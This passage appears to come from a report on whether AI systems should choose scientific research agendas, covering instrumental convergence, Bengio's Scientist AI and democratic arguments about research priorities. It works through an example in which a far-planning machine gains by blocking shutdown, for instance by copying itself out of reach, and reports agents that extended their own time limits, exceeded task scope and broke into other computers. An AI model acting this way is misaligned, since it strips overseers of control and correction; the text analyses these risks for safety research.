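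The history of general relativity shows a limit on which problems people can list in advance. In 1900 astronomers could have posed the problem of Mercury's orbit, whose slow drift Newton's theory did not fully explain. They had the measurements, and anyone could check whether a proposed explanation matched them. Nobody could have asked what shape space and time take around a star, because that question makes sense only within Einstein's theory of 1915. Karl Schwarzschild answered it for a perfectly spherical body soon after the theory appeared. A good solver, given the equations, might have found his answer in an afternoon. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, class his answer as a particular solution and general relativity as a new framework, though they note that the solution led to the idea of black holes.

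The drift in Mercury's orbit could in principle have led a machine to Einstein's theory. But an unseen planet near the Sun, or a small change to Newton's formula, could also have accounted for the drift. Any of these would have passed a test that required only a match with the measurements, and the simpler repairs would have been much easier to find. Einstein worked from principles about how the laws of physics should look to different observers, then used Mercury's orbit as a check. To reward the deeper answer, the people who posed the problem would have had to ask for a theory that also explained other things, some of which astronomers had not yet observed.

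Shalyt and colleagues think the main skill AI lacks in physics is posing the right question or inventing the right principle. They point out that early programs searched for explicit equations, while many of the best-known recent systems, including AlphaFold, predict accurately without offering a theory. They attribute this shift largely to human incentives, so it is not a fixed limit on AI. But as a result, many current answers to posed problems give people little help in thinking of the next question.

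### Would people run out of good questions?

Defenders of having people pose the problems can answer that people already have more open questions than anyone can work on. A website about one mathematician's interests listed 652 unsolved problems, and OpenAI found about 4,000 to try. Outside mathematics, nobody expects to run out of diseases to treat or materials to improve. Even a system that could never pose a question might be very useful.

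The supply of good questions is smaller, though. Bloom thought only about a tenth of the open Erdős problems belonged on his list, and a quarter of those were solved within about two months. At that pace, solvers would finish the list by the middle of 2027, but the rest will probably take longer because the easiest problems are usually solved first. Even so, a field that has spent decades accumulating good problems could use up many of them in a few years, and its rate of discovery would then depend on how fast people could pose new ones.

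Answers help people pose new problems. The day after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, someone asked on a mathematics forum how large the exponent could be, according to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). The question was natural only because the conjecture was false, and within weeks researchers were competing to improve the bound. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) builds on another OpenAI proof, which shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. An AI system helped with this next step too, as the acknowledgements credit Claude with noticing that part of the proof applied to a single colour.

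This cycle could continue for a long time, but it depends on people understanding the answers. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. A text classifier scored how much each one raised questions for later research. The AI accounts scored about 1.1 standard deviations lower than the human papers, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 1.9. They also included less about their methods. The sample is small, and many of the AI accounts come from companies announcing a success, which are unlikely to discuss unresolved questions at length. Ding measured the content of the texts, not what later researchers did with them. Still, if AI accounts leave out questions that a human author would have raised, other people have to find them.

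Developers could ask a science-only AI to list the assumptions it used, the cases its method could not handle and the most closely related statements it had failed to prove. The AI would not need a model of people to do this, and a mathematician could turn many of the items into new problems. In the electrolyte search, the machine could similarly report which property limited its best candidates. People would still have to decide which leads to follow, and a system that produced thousands would add to the 40 per cent of the work that would remain even if solving took no effort.

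## Does a system that sets its own research agenda become an agent?

If a fast solver produces more leads than its users can follow, people could let it pursue those leads on its own. It would then be running a research agenda, deciding what to work on over months or years and obtaining whatever the work requires. Safety researchers worry about this because of how long-range planning works, almost regardless of what the machine is studying.

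An agent chooses actions over time for their effect on the world. A program that ranks a list of questions is not an agent, however good its rankings are, because they have no effect until people act on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats agency as a matter of degree and divides it into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of things a system can do). People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but can change almost nothing around them. A chess program prefers winning to losing but can only move pieces.

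To run its own research agenda, a machine would have to judge which questions were promising, prefer the same kinds of knowledge from one month to the next, and control laboratories, money or computers.

### The value of looking further ahead

In a hypothetical example, a machine scores its options by the information it expects to gain. Option A, an experiment, yields 3 bits at every step. Option B yields nothing for one step, while the machine obtains an instrument, and 10 bits at every step after that.

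| Steps the machine looks ahead | Bits from A | Bits from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | B |
| 3 | 9 | 20 | B |
| 10 | 30 | 90 | B |

A machine that looks one step ahead takes A every time, so it never gets the instrument. A machine that looks three steps ahead takes B, because B yields 20 bits over those steps and A yields 9. It acquires equipment because equipment leads to more bits, though its designers never told it to.

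Bigger investments become worthwhile for a machine that looks further ahead. If obtaining the instrument took 30 steps, B would beat A only for a machine that looked at least 43 steps ahead. A good research programme needs some of this patience, since a new telescope or accelerator produces no results for years.

### Why the subject hardly matters

The same arithmetic applies if we replace the instrument with faster computers or access to a hospital's records. It also applies to staying switched on. Suppose the machine now has its instrument and gains 10 bits a step, but after each step there is a one in ten chance that people end the project. The machine could use one step, gaining nothing, to remove that risk completely, perhaps by copying itself somewhere people can't reach.

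| Steps the machine looks ahead | Expected bits if it carries on | Bits if it first prevents shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 20 |
| 5 | 41 | 40 |
| 6 | 47 | 50 |
| 20 | 88 | 190 |

A machine has a reason to interfere with the people in charge of it once it plans six steps ahead rather than five. This is true whether the information it gathers is about magnets, parasites or prime numbers.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the argument that capable agents with very different goals should tend to seek continued operation, more resources and better abilities, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds control and knowledge of one's environment to these shared aims, and points out that the environment includes people.

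The argument is about what a planner would choose if it had the option and predicted the results correctly. A program that can only pick which of fifty stored datasets to analyse next cannot buy a computer or block a shutdown, however far ahead it plans. Developers could also penalise a planner for interfering with people, but they would have to define interference, and the planner would gain from any case their definition missed. The danger therefore depends on how far ahead the machine plans and what it can do.

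A long agenda would also make it harder to keep a machine ignorant of people. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a formal proof that any agent capable of a wide range of multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that more complex goals require more accurate models. For a machine doing research in the real world, the environment includes the people who own the telescope, approve the budget and can switch the machine off. Its model of them need not be psychological, since a timetable might be enough to predict when the telescope is free. But the more an agenda depends on other people's decisions, the more the machine gains by predicting them. This supports Shah's fear that a vastly capable system with any goals would end up studying the people who hold the resources.

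### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to do science without being an agent. It has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the available data and gives each a probability, which is higher for theories that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and uses all these theories, weighted by their probabilities, to compute the probability that the answer is correct.

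The proposed system could still help choose experiments. When several theories fit the data, an experiment generator would suggest experiments likely to tell them apart, favouring those with the highest expected information gain. People would then run the experiments and add the results to the data.

Taking goals out of a system that answers questions is hard because its answers affect what people do. A machine that learned to maximise its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded, compares this to a World Cup footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

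The 2025 proposal has several defences against this:

- The training objective uses a fixed set of data, so the system cannot improve its score by changing the world.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it hard to pursue a goal over time.
- Users can ask what would happen in a hypothetical world where the system's answer had no effect.
- When the system designs an experiment, its users can rule out plans that tamper with the source of the information, such as altering the measuring equipment.
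- A separate copy of the system estimates the harm an answer or experiment could do, and blocks it if the risk is too high.

These defences work best when people ask for one prediction or one experiment. The authors concede that asking for a plan of action could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even without a reward, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, doing it, and feeding back the result.

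Scientist AI therefore leaves much of the planning to people. In the instrument example, people could ask how much they would probably learn with and without the instrument, then compare the two answers, 20 bits and 9 bits, themselves. This works if somebody has already thought of the instrument. If they instead asked for the best fifty-step research programme, they would be asking for a plan of action. Having people carry out the steps would offer little protection if they couldn't tell what some of them were for.

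Unlike STEM AI, which limits what a system knows, Scientist AI limits what it pursues. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the original Scientist AI proposal does not define the scope of the world model, which may include people's social and mental lives. Scientist AI's designers want it to understand agents, including deceptive ones, without becoming one.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system would record most human writing as evidence that somebody said something, and estimate separately whether it was true. It would record the text "ignore your instructions" as the fact that someone wrote those words, so it would have no reason to obey them. Its training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers.

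They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even after a safety check, would raise the risk of some specified harm above a chosen limit. The argument concerns harms that require many wrong safety judgements, all in the direction that helps the harm along. Their theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, R is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a proportion.

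Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R might be tiny with a chatbot that harms 100 users, each over 100 conversational turns, while the predictor wrongly approves all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the proportion that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem does not assume independence, and a single flaw could cause thousands of mistakes at once. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice, and that their case for both being small is still a conjecture.

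The theorem also covers only the predictor. Bengio and his co-authors consider the objection that a competitive AI system must run experiments, gather information and adapt. They answer that people, or separate code that people can inspect, could consult the predictor and then act. The system could use tools such as databases and simulations to improve its answer to the current question, but its developers must not train the predictor on the effects of its actions. They leave the safety of agents built this way to future work. A machine that ran a long research agenda would be one of those agents, so the theorem doesn't show that it would be safe.

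### Does useful science need an agent?

Ross King's team built Adam, a robot that studied the functions of genes in yeast. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory equipment and updated the probability of each hypothesis. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) credits Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. He argues that an AI scientist has to be an "integrated scientific agent" and not just a larger prediction program. A predictive model usually receives its problem, data and measure of success from people, and doesn't decide which experiment would settle a question.

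Adam is good evidence that a machine can run the whole cycle, but it had little agency. It worked on yeast genes because its designers had built it to, and it could do only what its equipment allowed. Scientist AI could in principle have suggested similar experiments for people to run. The main drawback would have been slower work, which matters more as the number of experiments grows. King also thinks that people are still better than machines at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".

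Another objection is that pursuing a goal leads to ideas nobody would have predicted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that became famous for its 37th move, which broke a convention that players learn as children. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then abandoned some in favor of its own, which professionals now study. Both systems learned by trying to win. A program that only predicted strong players' moves would probably not have chosen the 37th move.

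But AlphaGo found it without affecting anything outside the game. A computer can simulate every consequence of a move in Go, and it can check a proof or search for a shorter theory in the same way. Scientist AI's designers allow this kind of search. LawZero's *Research* describes a version in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator judges them, which is meant to allow creative thought without giving the system goals in the world. The designers' case is weaker for research that depends on thousands of physical experiments, each chosen in light of the last, because waiting for people could make the research very slow.

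Searching in a simulation isn't perfectly safe either. Dharna and colleagues found that systems trained to maximise a score often exploit loopholes in it or break constraints that their developers thought were secure. They attribute these failures to the same process that produces the discoveries. Suppressing every unexpected solution would lose some good ideas, so a developer who wants to keep them would have to check which solutions exploit loopholes or break constraints.

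### Four ways to share the work

Developers have options besides a passive predictor and an independent agent. The designs below differ in how far ahead the machine looks and who acts. The last column shows what happens to the instrument in the earlier example.

| Design | How far ahead the machine looks | Who acts | Who obtains the instrument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine ranks a list that people wrote | Not at all | People | People, if somebody put it on the list |
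| The machine suggests the most informative next experiment | One result | People, or a robot with fixed equipment | Nobody, unless people think of it |
| The machine proposes an agenda and people approve it | Several steps | People, or the machine with their permission | Whoever people allow to |
| The machine runs its own agenda | As far as it can plan | The machine | The machine |

Compared with planning ahead, the one-step design loses the most science in fields that need expensive preparation, but it loses little where experiments are cheap and the equipment already exists, as in much drug screening. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also considers narrow agents that control only the apparatus in their own field. Such an agent could plan many steps ahead with a microscope and some chemicals but have no way to buy computers. It might still collude with other systems that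 have different skills.

The safety of an agenda that people approve depends on how the machine scores its proposals. Suppose people approve five steps at a time. If the score counts only those five steps, the machine in the earlier example gains nothing by preventing a shutdown, but it also has no reason to propose an instrument that takes 30 steps to obtain. If the score includes what the instrument will yield after the approved stage, the machine will propose it, but it will again have a reason to avoid a shutdown. People could avoid this tradeoff by thinking of the long investments themselves and giving the machine the short stages.

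Approval is also less reliable when people don't fully understand what they are approving. A human-free machine knows little about what its judges like, which gives it the same advantage here as in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example. But its plan could still include a step that nobody recognises as harmful, particularly if the science is new.

Few systems fully set their own research agenda. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a small-scale example called Albert. One part of Albert makes the first observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments of varying risk, and a "Director" chooses the most useful hypothesis to test next. Albert continues until it judges that it has found all the laws. Albert decides how to investigate, but people decided that it should look for laws and what equipment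 it could use.

### What agents have done so far

In 2024 Sakana AI reported that The AI Scientist, its paper-writing system, sometimes edited the code to extend its time limit when experiments took too long, instead of making the experiments run faster. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported more serious cases, in which agents exceeded the scope of their tasks and broke into other organisations' computers during security tests.

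All these agents were pursuing tasks that people had assigned, so the cases are not evidence about machines that set their own agendas. They do show that an agent may treat a restriction as something it can change to finish its task. The time-limit case fits the argument about instrumental goals, because more time would help with almost any experiment, but long-range planning isn't needed to explain it. The limit was a number in a file that the system could edit, and changing it was probably the easiest way to stop the error. These agents had also learned from human writing, which includes many examples of programmers doing the same.

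If an agent can exceed its limits during an assigned task that lasts hours, it would have more opportunities to do so under an agenda that lasts years, and it would encounter more limits. How much more often it would exceed them is unknown and would depend on what the agent could access.

### The price of an indifferent goal

A curiosity objective that makes no reference to humans has the safety advantages that Kumar and Garrabrant saw in avoiding human models, but it also gives no weight to people. Releasing a disease in a city would reveal a great deal about how it spreads, so the experiment would score highly if only information gained counted, with nothing subtracted for the people who fell ill.

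LawZero accepts that its own predictor, too, would not care about moral principles, though it could estimate whether an action violates one. LawZero regards this indifference as an advantage, since a system with no stake in the outcome has no reason to slant its answers. That is plausible for a system that only answers questions, because its indifference can do harm only through what people do with the answers. The argument is weak for a machine that acts over years, because such a machine would have a stake in how much it learns.

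Scientist AI's remedy is a safety check. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system refuses to answer. A science-only AI could make the first estimate from chemistry alone. The second requires some model of what people would do with a recipe for poison.

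Kumar and Garrabrant's restriction therefore makes it harder for a machine to check its own agenda for harm. People could give it a list of forbidden experiments, which would stop it from releasing a disease but might miss dangers nobody had foreseen. Otherwise people, or a separate system that does model people, would have to screen its proposals. That is manageable if the machine suggests one experiment at a time and people run it. If the machine has its own laboratory and a long agenda, screening has to keep up with its work, and delays would leave the machine with less information. A machine that plans far ahead and is rewarded only for information would then have a reason to avoid screening.

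## If a machine could choose well, should people still make the choice?

One reason not to let machines choose research problems is that they cannot know human purposes well enough. Another is that the choice belongs to people, even if machines could make it well. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns what machines know and can do, so better machines could overturn it. The second reason would hold however good machines became.

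King writes that an AI cannot determine on its own which human needs should have priority. But he describes people's advantage in choosing important questions as a present tendency, and he expects machines to take over some of their tasks. His more lasting reason for leaving the choice to people is that choosing an objective is "a political and ethical decision", because scarce research money benefits some groups and not others. He thinks an AI scientist may pursue an objective efficiently but should not decide by itself whether that objective is socially desirable.

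### Where a decision gets its authority

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) defends human choice even assuming that AI does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less effort. The paper also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI might know human values perfectly.

They argue that people work out what they value partly by deliberating with one another, so values are not fixed facts, and that decisions about research priorities get their authority from this deliberation. They compare this to an election in which an AI could predict the winner with certainty. Announcing the result would still not replace the vote, because the outcome's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

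The claim about authority can give people a reason to make the choice themselves even when the claim about values does not. Suppose a hundred citizens are choosing between research on malaria and research on clean water. If they would choose malaria in 60 per cent of possible meetings and water in the rest, depending on who spoke first, there is no single answer for a machine to predict. A machine that announced malaria would settle a question the citizens had not settled. If they would choose malaria in every meeting, a machine could predict the outcome correctly, and only the claim about authority would give them a reason to meet.

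The analogy doesn't fit current science well, because citizens rarely vote on research. Heidari and Mohseni accept that scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected, and that an AI that combined the public's preferences might serve those people better. They see this as a reason to include more people in the deliberation. That is a reasonable goal, but governments still have to decide what to do in the meantime. The alternative to the machine may be a committee of a dozen professors, which has authority only because an elected government appointed it. A government could appoint a machine in the same way.

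### Who answers for the choice?

Accountability is one reason to treat the committee and the machine differently. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, imagines that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. He accepts that machines could help a great deal with selecting projects, which also involves reasoning. But he argues that authority and public legitimacy must still come from an institution. People have a reason to be careful with authority because they can suffer for misusing it, and present AI agents are not accountable in this way. As King puts it, nobody can dismiss or imprison an AI system, and it cannot compensate those it harms.

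This argument depends on current institutions, so it may not last as long as the argument from authority. Heidari and Mohseni point out that communities decide who has the standing to answer for scientific claims, and have changed their minds about this before. If AI systems gained that standing, they say, the wider community would have to decide how to share the direction of research with them.

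Accountability also has to cover the rules that narrow the options, not just the final approval. DeBardeleben describes a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents generate 10,000 candidates and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme picks six to make, and only two fit the instrument schedule. A project leader may then have to choose between the candidate researchers would learn more from and the one that matters more to an urgent mission. By then the agents have removed 9,960 candidates, so much of the choice depends on the rule they used. DeBardeleben therefore wants every ranking rule to have an owner within the institution and a record of how it changes.

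Heidari and Mohseni note that nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a question that an AI ranked first. They ask instead that a named researcher take responsibility for each question, endorse it for reasons they can state, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. These conditions would help, but a researcher could meet the second by repeating reasons the AI supplied.

### An independent check and its costs

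Human direction also provides an independent check on an AI's proposals. If an AI proposed a distorted agenda, a second copy of the same AI might well approve it. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this benefit would matter less if people could verify an AI's aims in some other way. The check's independence also depends on where people get their information. King warns that human and machine judgements can share errors because both rely on the same literature. Citizens who learned about the options only from an AI's briefings would be judging its proposals using information it had supplied.

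Heidari and Mohseni admit that human judgement can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. They still want people to set the standards for judging proposals and to override them openly, so that others can contest the decision. They don't ask people to ignore better proposals. Communities would deliberate fully on important decisions and delegate many routine ones, as legislatures do.

If a disease kills 400,000 people a year and deliberation delays an effective treatment by three months, about 100,000 people die during the delay. Usually the delay would be shorter, because people can deliberate while research continues, and one decision about priorities can guide thousands of later choices. In exceptional emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do research without waiting for people to understand it, but people would still decide what the research was for.

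Involving people can also make decisions worse. King cites an analysis of 106 experimental studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly at making decisions. When the AI was already better, adding a person often reduced performance. But these studies needed an agreed measure of performance, which doesn't exist when people disagree about whether sickness matters more than hunger. The result is therefore stronger evidence against people second-guessing which compound will work than against people deciding which disease to treat.

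### Kitcher's ideal citizens

Heidari and Mohseni credit Kitcher with the idea that deliberation settles which questions are significant. But he bases this idea on his ideal of well-ordered science, which would allow a machine to choose if it chose correctly.

Kitcher imagines citizens with different preferences who learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve. They revise their preferences in response to the facts and one another's needs, and agree on which issues to address and how much each matters. *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how impartial experts then estimate the chances of success, a disinterested arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the citizens vote for the one that best reflects the community's wishes. Kitcher calls science well-ordered if it pursues the research these citizens would have chosen.

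*Well-Ordered Science’s Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) quotes Kitcher as saying that imitating his ideal deliberation with a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because deliberation among real people is imperfect and costly. Institutions need only choose roughly the same projects as the ideal deliberation would. By this standard, a machine that chose those projects would do as well as a parliament that did.

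Larroulet Philippi distinguishes ideals that consist of an answer from ideals that consist of a procedure. Kitcher's research agenda is an answer, like a principle of justice that people can apply without repeating the argument for it. Democracy is a procedure, because people have to vote before anyone knows who should govern. Heidari and Mohseni treat the research agenda as a procedure too. A perfect predictor could therefore take over the choice on Kitcher's view but not on theirs.

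Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, gives some reasons to side with Heidari and Mohseni. He asks whether the usual arguments for democracy would justify following a vote that never took place. One argument is that taking part improves citizens' character, which an imaginary vote cannot do. Another is that voting lets people govern themselves, which they don't do when someone else works out what they would have decided. A third is that democracies make better decisions, but Keren replies that people are bad at predicting what an ideal democracy would decide.

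An accurate machine would remove that last obstacle, but the argument would then apply to government as well as science. Keren says that if institutions could get the benefits of democracy by consulting hypothetical votes, there would be a powerful argument against using real votes to govern the state. Anyone who wants a machine to set the research agenda because it would choose what the public would choose must therefore explain why it should not replace elections too. One possible answer is that voters could still dismiss a government that relied on a bad research agenda.

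Keren also doubts that everyone should have an equal say in every scientific question. If the answer to a question has no foreseeable use, the choice of whether to pursue it tends to matter most to the scientists who work on such questions, so a utilitarian might give them more say. By the same reasoning, a machine that chose all the conjectures in pure mathematics could make mathematicians worse off even if it chose well.

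### Could anyone know what they would choose?

Larroulet Philippi thinks nobody can know what Kitcher's citizens would decide. These citizens represent everyone affected by research, including people not yet born, and they must produce a complete list of projects and say how much support each should get. Kitcher does claim to know one of their answers, the fair-share principle. It gives each disease research in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside differences in how hard diseases are to treat. Larroulet Philippi replies that equally reasonable citizens might prefer other principles.

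Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on two diseases that cause the same total suffering. One affects only poor people and the other only well-off people. Progress against the first costs three times as much, and each extra dollar spent on a disease achieves as much as the last.

| Principle | Disease of the poor | Disease of the well off |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share | $50m | $50m |
| Greatest total progress | $0 | $100m |
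| Equal expected progress | $75m | $25m |
| Fair share, counting the suffering of the poor double | $67m | $33m |

A machine could calculate any row from a few facts, but Kitcher's description of the citizens does not show which row they would choose. Comparing a disease with a question in cosmology is even harder, because no single measure applies to both.

A machine might predict the citizens' choice better than a philosopher could, but nobody could check its prediction, because the citizens never meet. Researchers could convene real panels and see whether the machine predicted their votes. But Larroulet Philippi doubts that a real panel could come close to an ideal one, whose members understand many lines of research and are dedicated to promoting one another's wishes. A machine could predict the votes of real panels accurately and still be wrong about what an ideal panel would choose.

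Keren suggests a more modest use for the ideal. If the actual agenda differs from what informed citizens would probably approve, that is a sign that something may have gone wrong. A machine could point out such differences without deciding anything.

### Polanyi's objection to steering

Polanyi would have rejected both the citizens and the machine as planners. In a passage quoted by Márta Fehér, he called the aim of guiding science towards social benefit "impossible and nonsensical". He compared scientists to helpers on a joint task who each respond to what the others have just achieved. Because nobody knows the result in advance, he thought, the work can proceed only step by step, and it goes best when the person most competent to take each step decides on it.

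This argument is about who has the relevant knowledge, so if a machine were the most competent judge of the next step, Polanyi's rule would seem to give it the decision. The rule counts against one machine planning all of science, but much less against many machines each choosing their own next step.

Fehér objects that Polanyi exempts science from democratic control and does not let the public judge it even by its results. Polanyi's argument is also about what helps science advance, and science could advance quickly while neglecting the diseases of the poor. The American health research grants discussed earlier suggest that a government can choose an area and leave scientists to choose the steps within it.

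### The case for a fairer machine

Current research priorities serve some people badly. Keren reports an estimate that only 10 per cent of health research money goes to the diseases responsible for 90 per cent of humanity's burden of disease. If so, the other diseases receive 81 times as much money for each unit of burden. Someone with a neglected disease might reasonably ask why she should wait for people to deliberate better when their deliberations so far have ignored her.

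A system that modelled everyone's needs could weigh them equally. It could include people who never attend a public consultation or whose language no official reads, and it would have no career to protect. Committees may never match this, even with careful reforms.

The machine's choices would still depend on who controlled it. King expects private companies to direct AI scientists towards profitable products, and states to favour national power or industrial competitiveness. Human institutions have the same problem, and *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* argues that Kitcher's ideal takes too little account of how commercial science has become. But if a machine's choices were presented as representing everyone's interests, its owner's priorities could be harder to see. King wants affected communities to help set objectives and to be able to appeal against decisions.

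### How much a fair chooser would need to know

Correcting the worst unfairness would take little knowledge of people. A science-only AI with a table of disease burdens and the fair-share principle could recommend more research on neglected diseases without knowing how anyone thinks. But people would have chosen the principle, and so would have set most of the agenda.

Choosing fairly across all of science would take far more. Kitcher holds that well-being depends on the person, so weighing education against health requires knowing what different people want from their lives. To imitate his citizens, a machine would also have to predict how people change their minds when they learn the facts and hear from one another, and what future generations will care about. It would need a detailed psychological model of humanity, which a science-only AI is meant to lack. Such a model is also well suited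 to manipulation, because a system that can predict which briefing would change a citizen's mind could select briefings that lead citizens to a particular agenda.

Developers could divide the work between two systems, one that models people and recommends problems, and a science-only AI that solves them. The solver would learn little more about people than it would from a committee's list. The recommender might still manipulate people, but developers could limit it to publishing a ranked list with its reasons, which people could reject. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that proposes research agendas in this way, as long as people decide. For the decision to be a real check, people would also need information about the options from sources other than the recommender.
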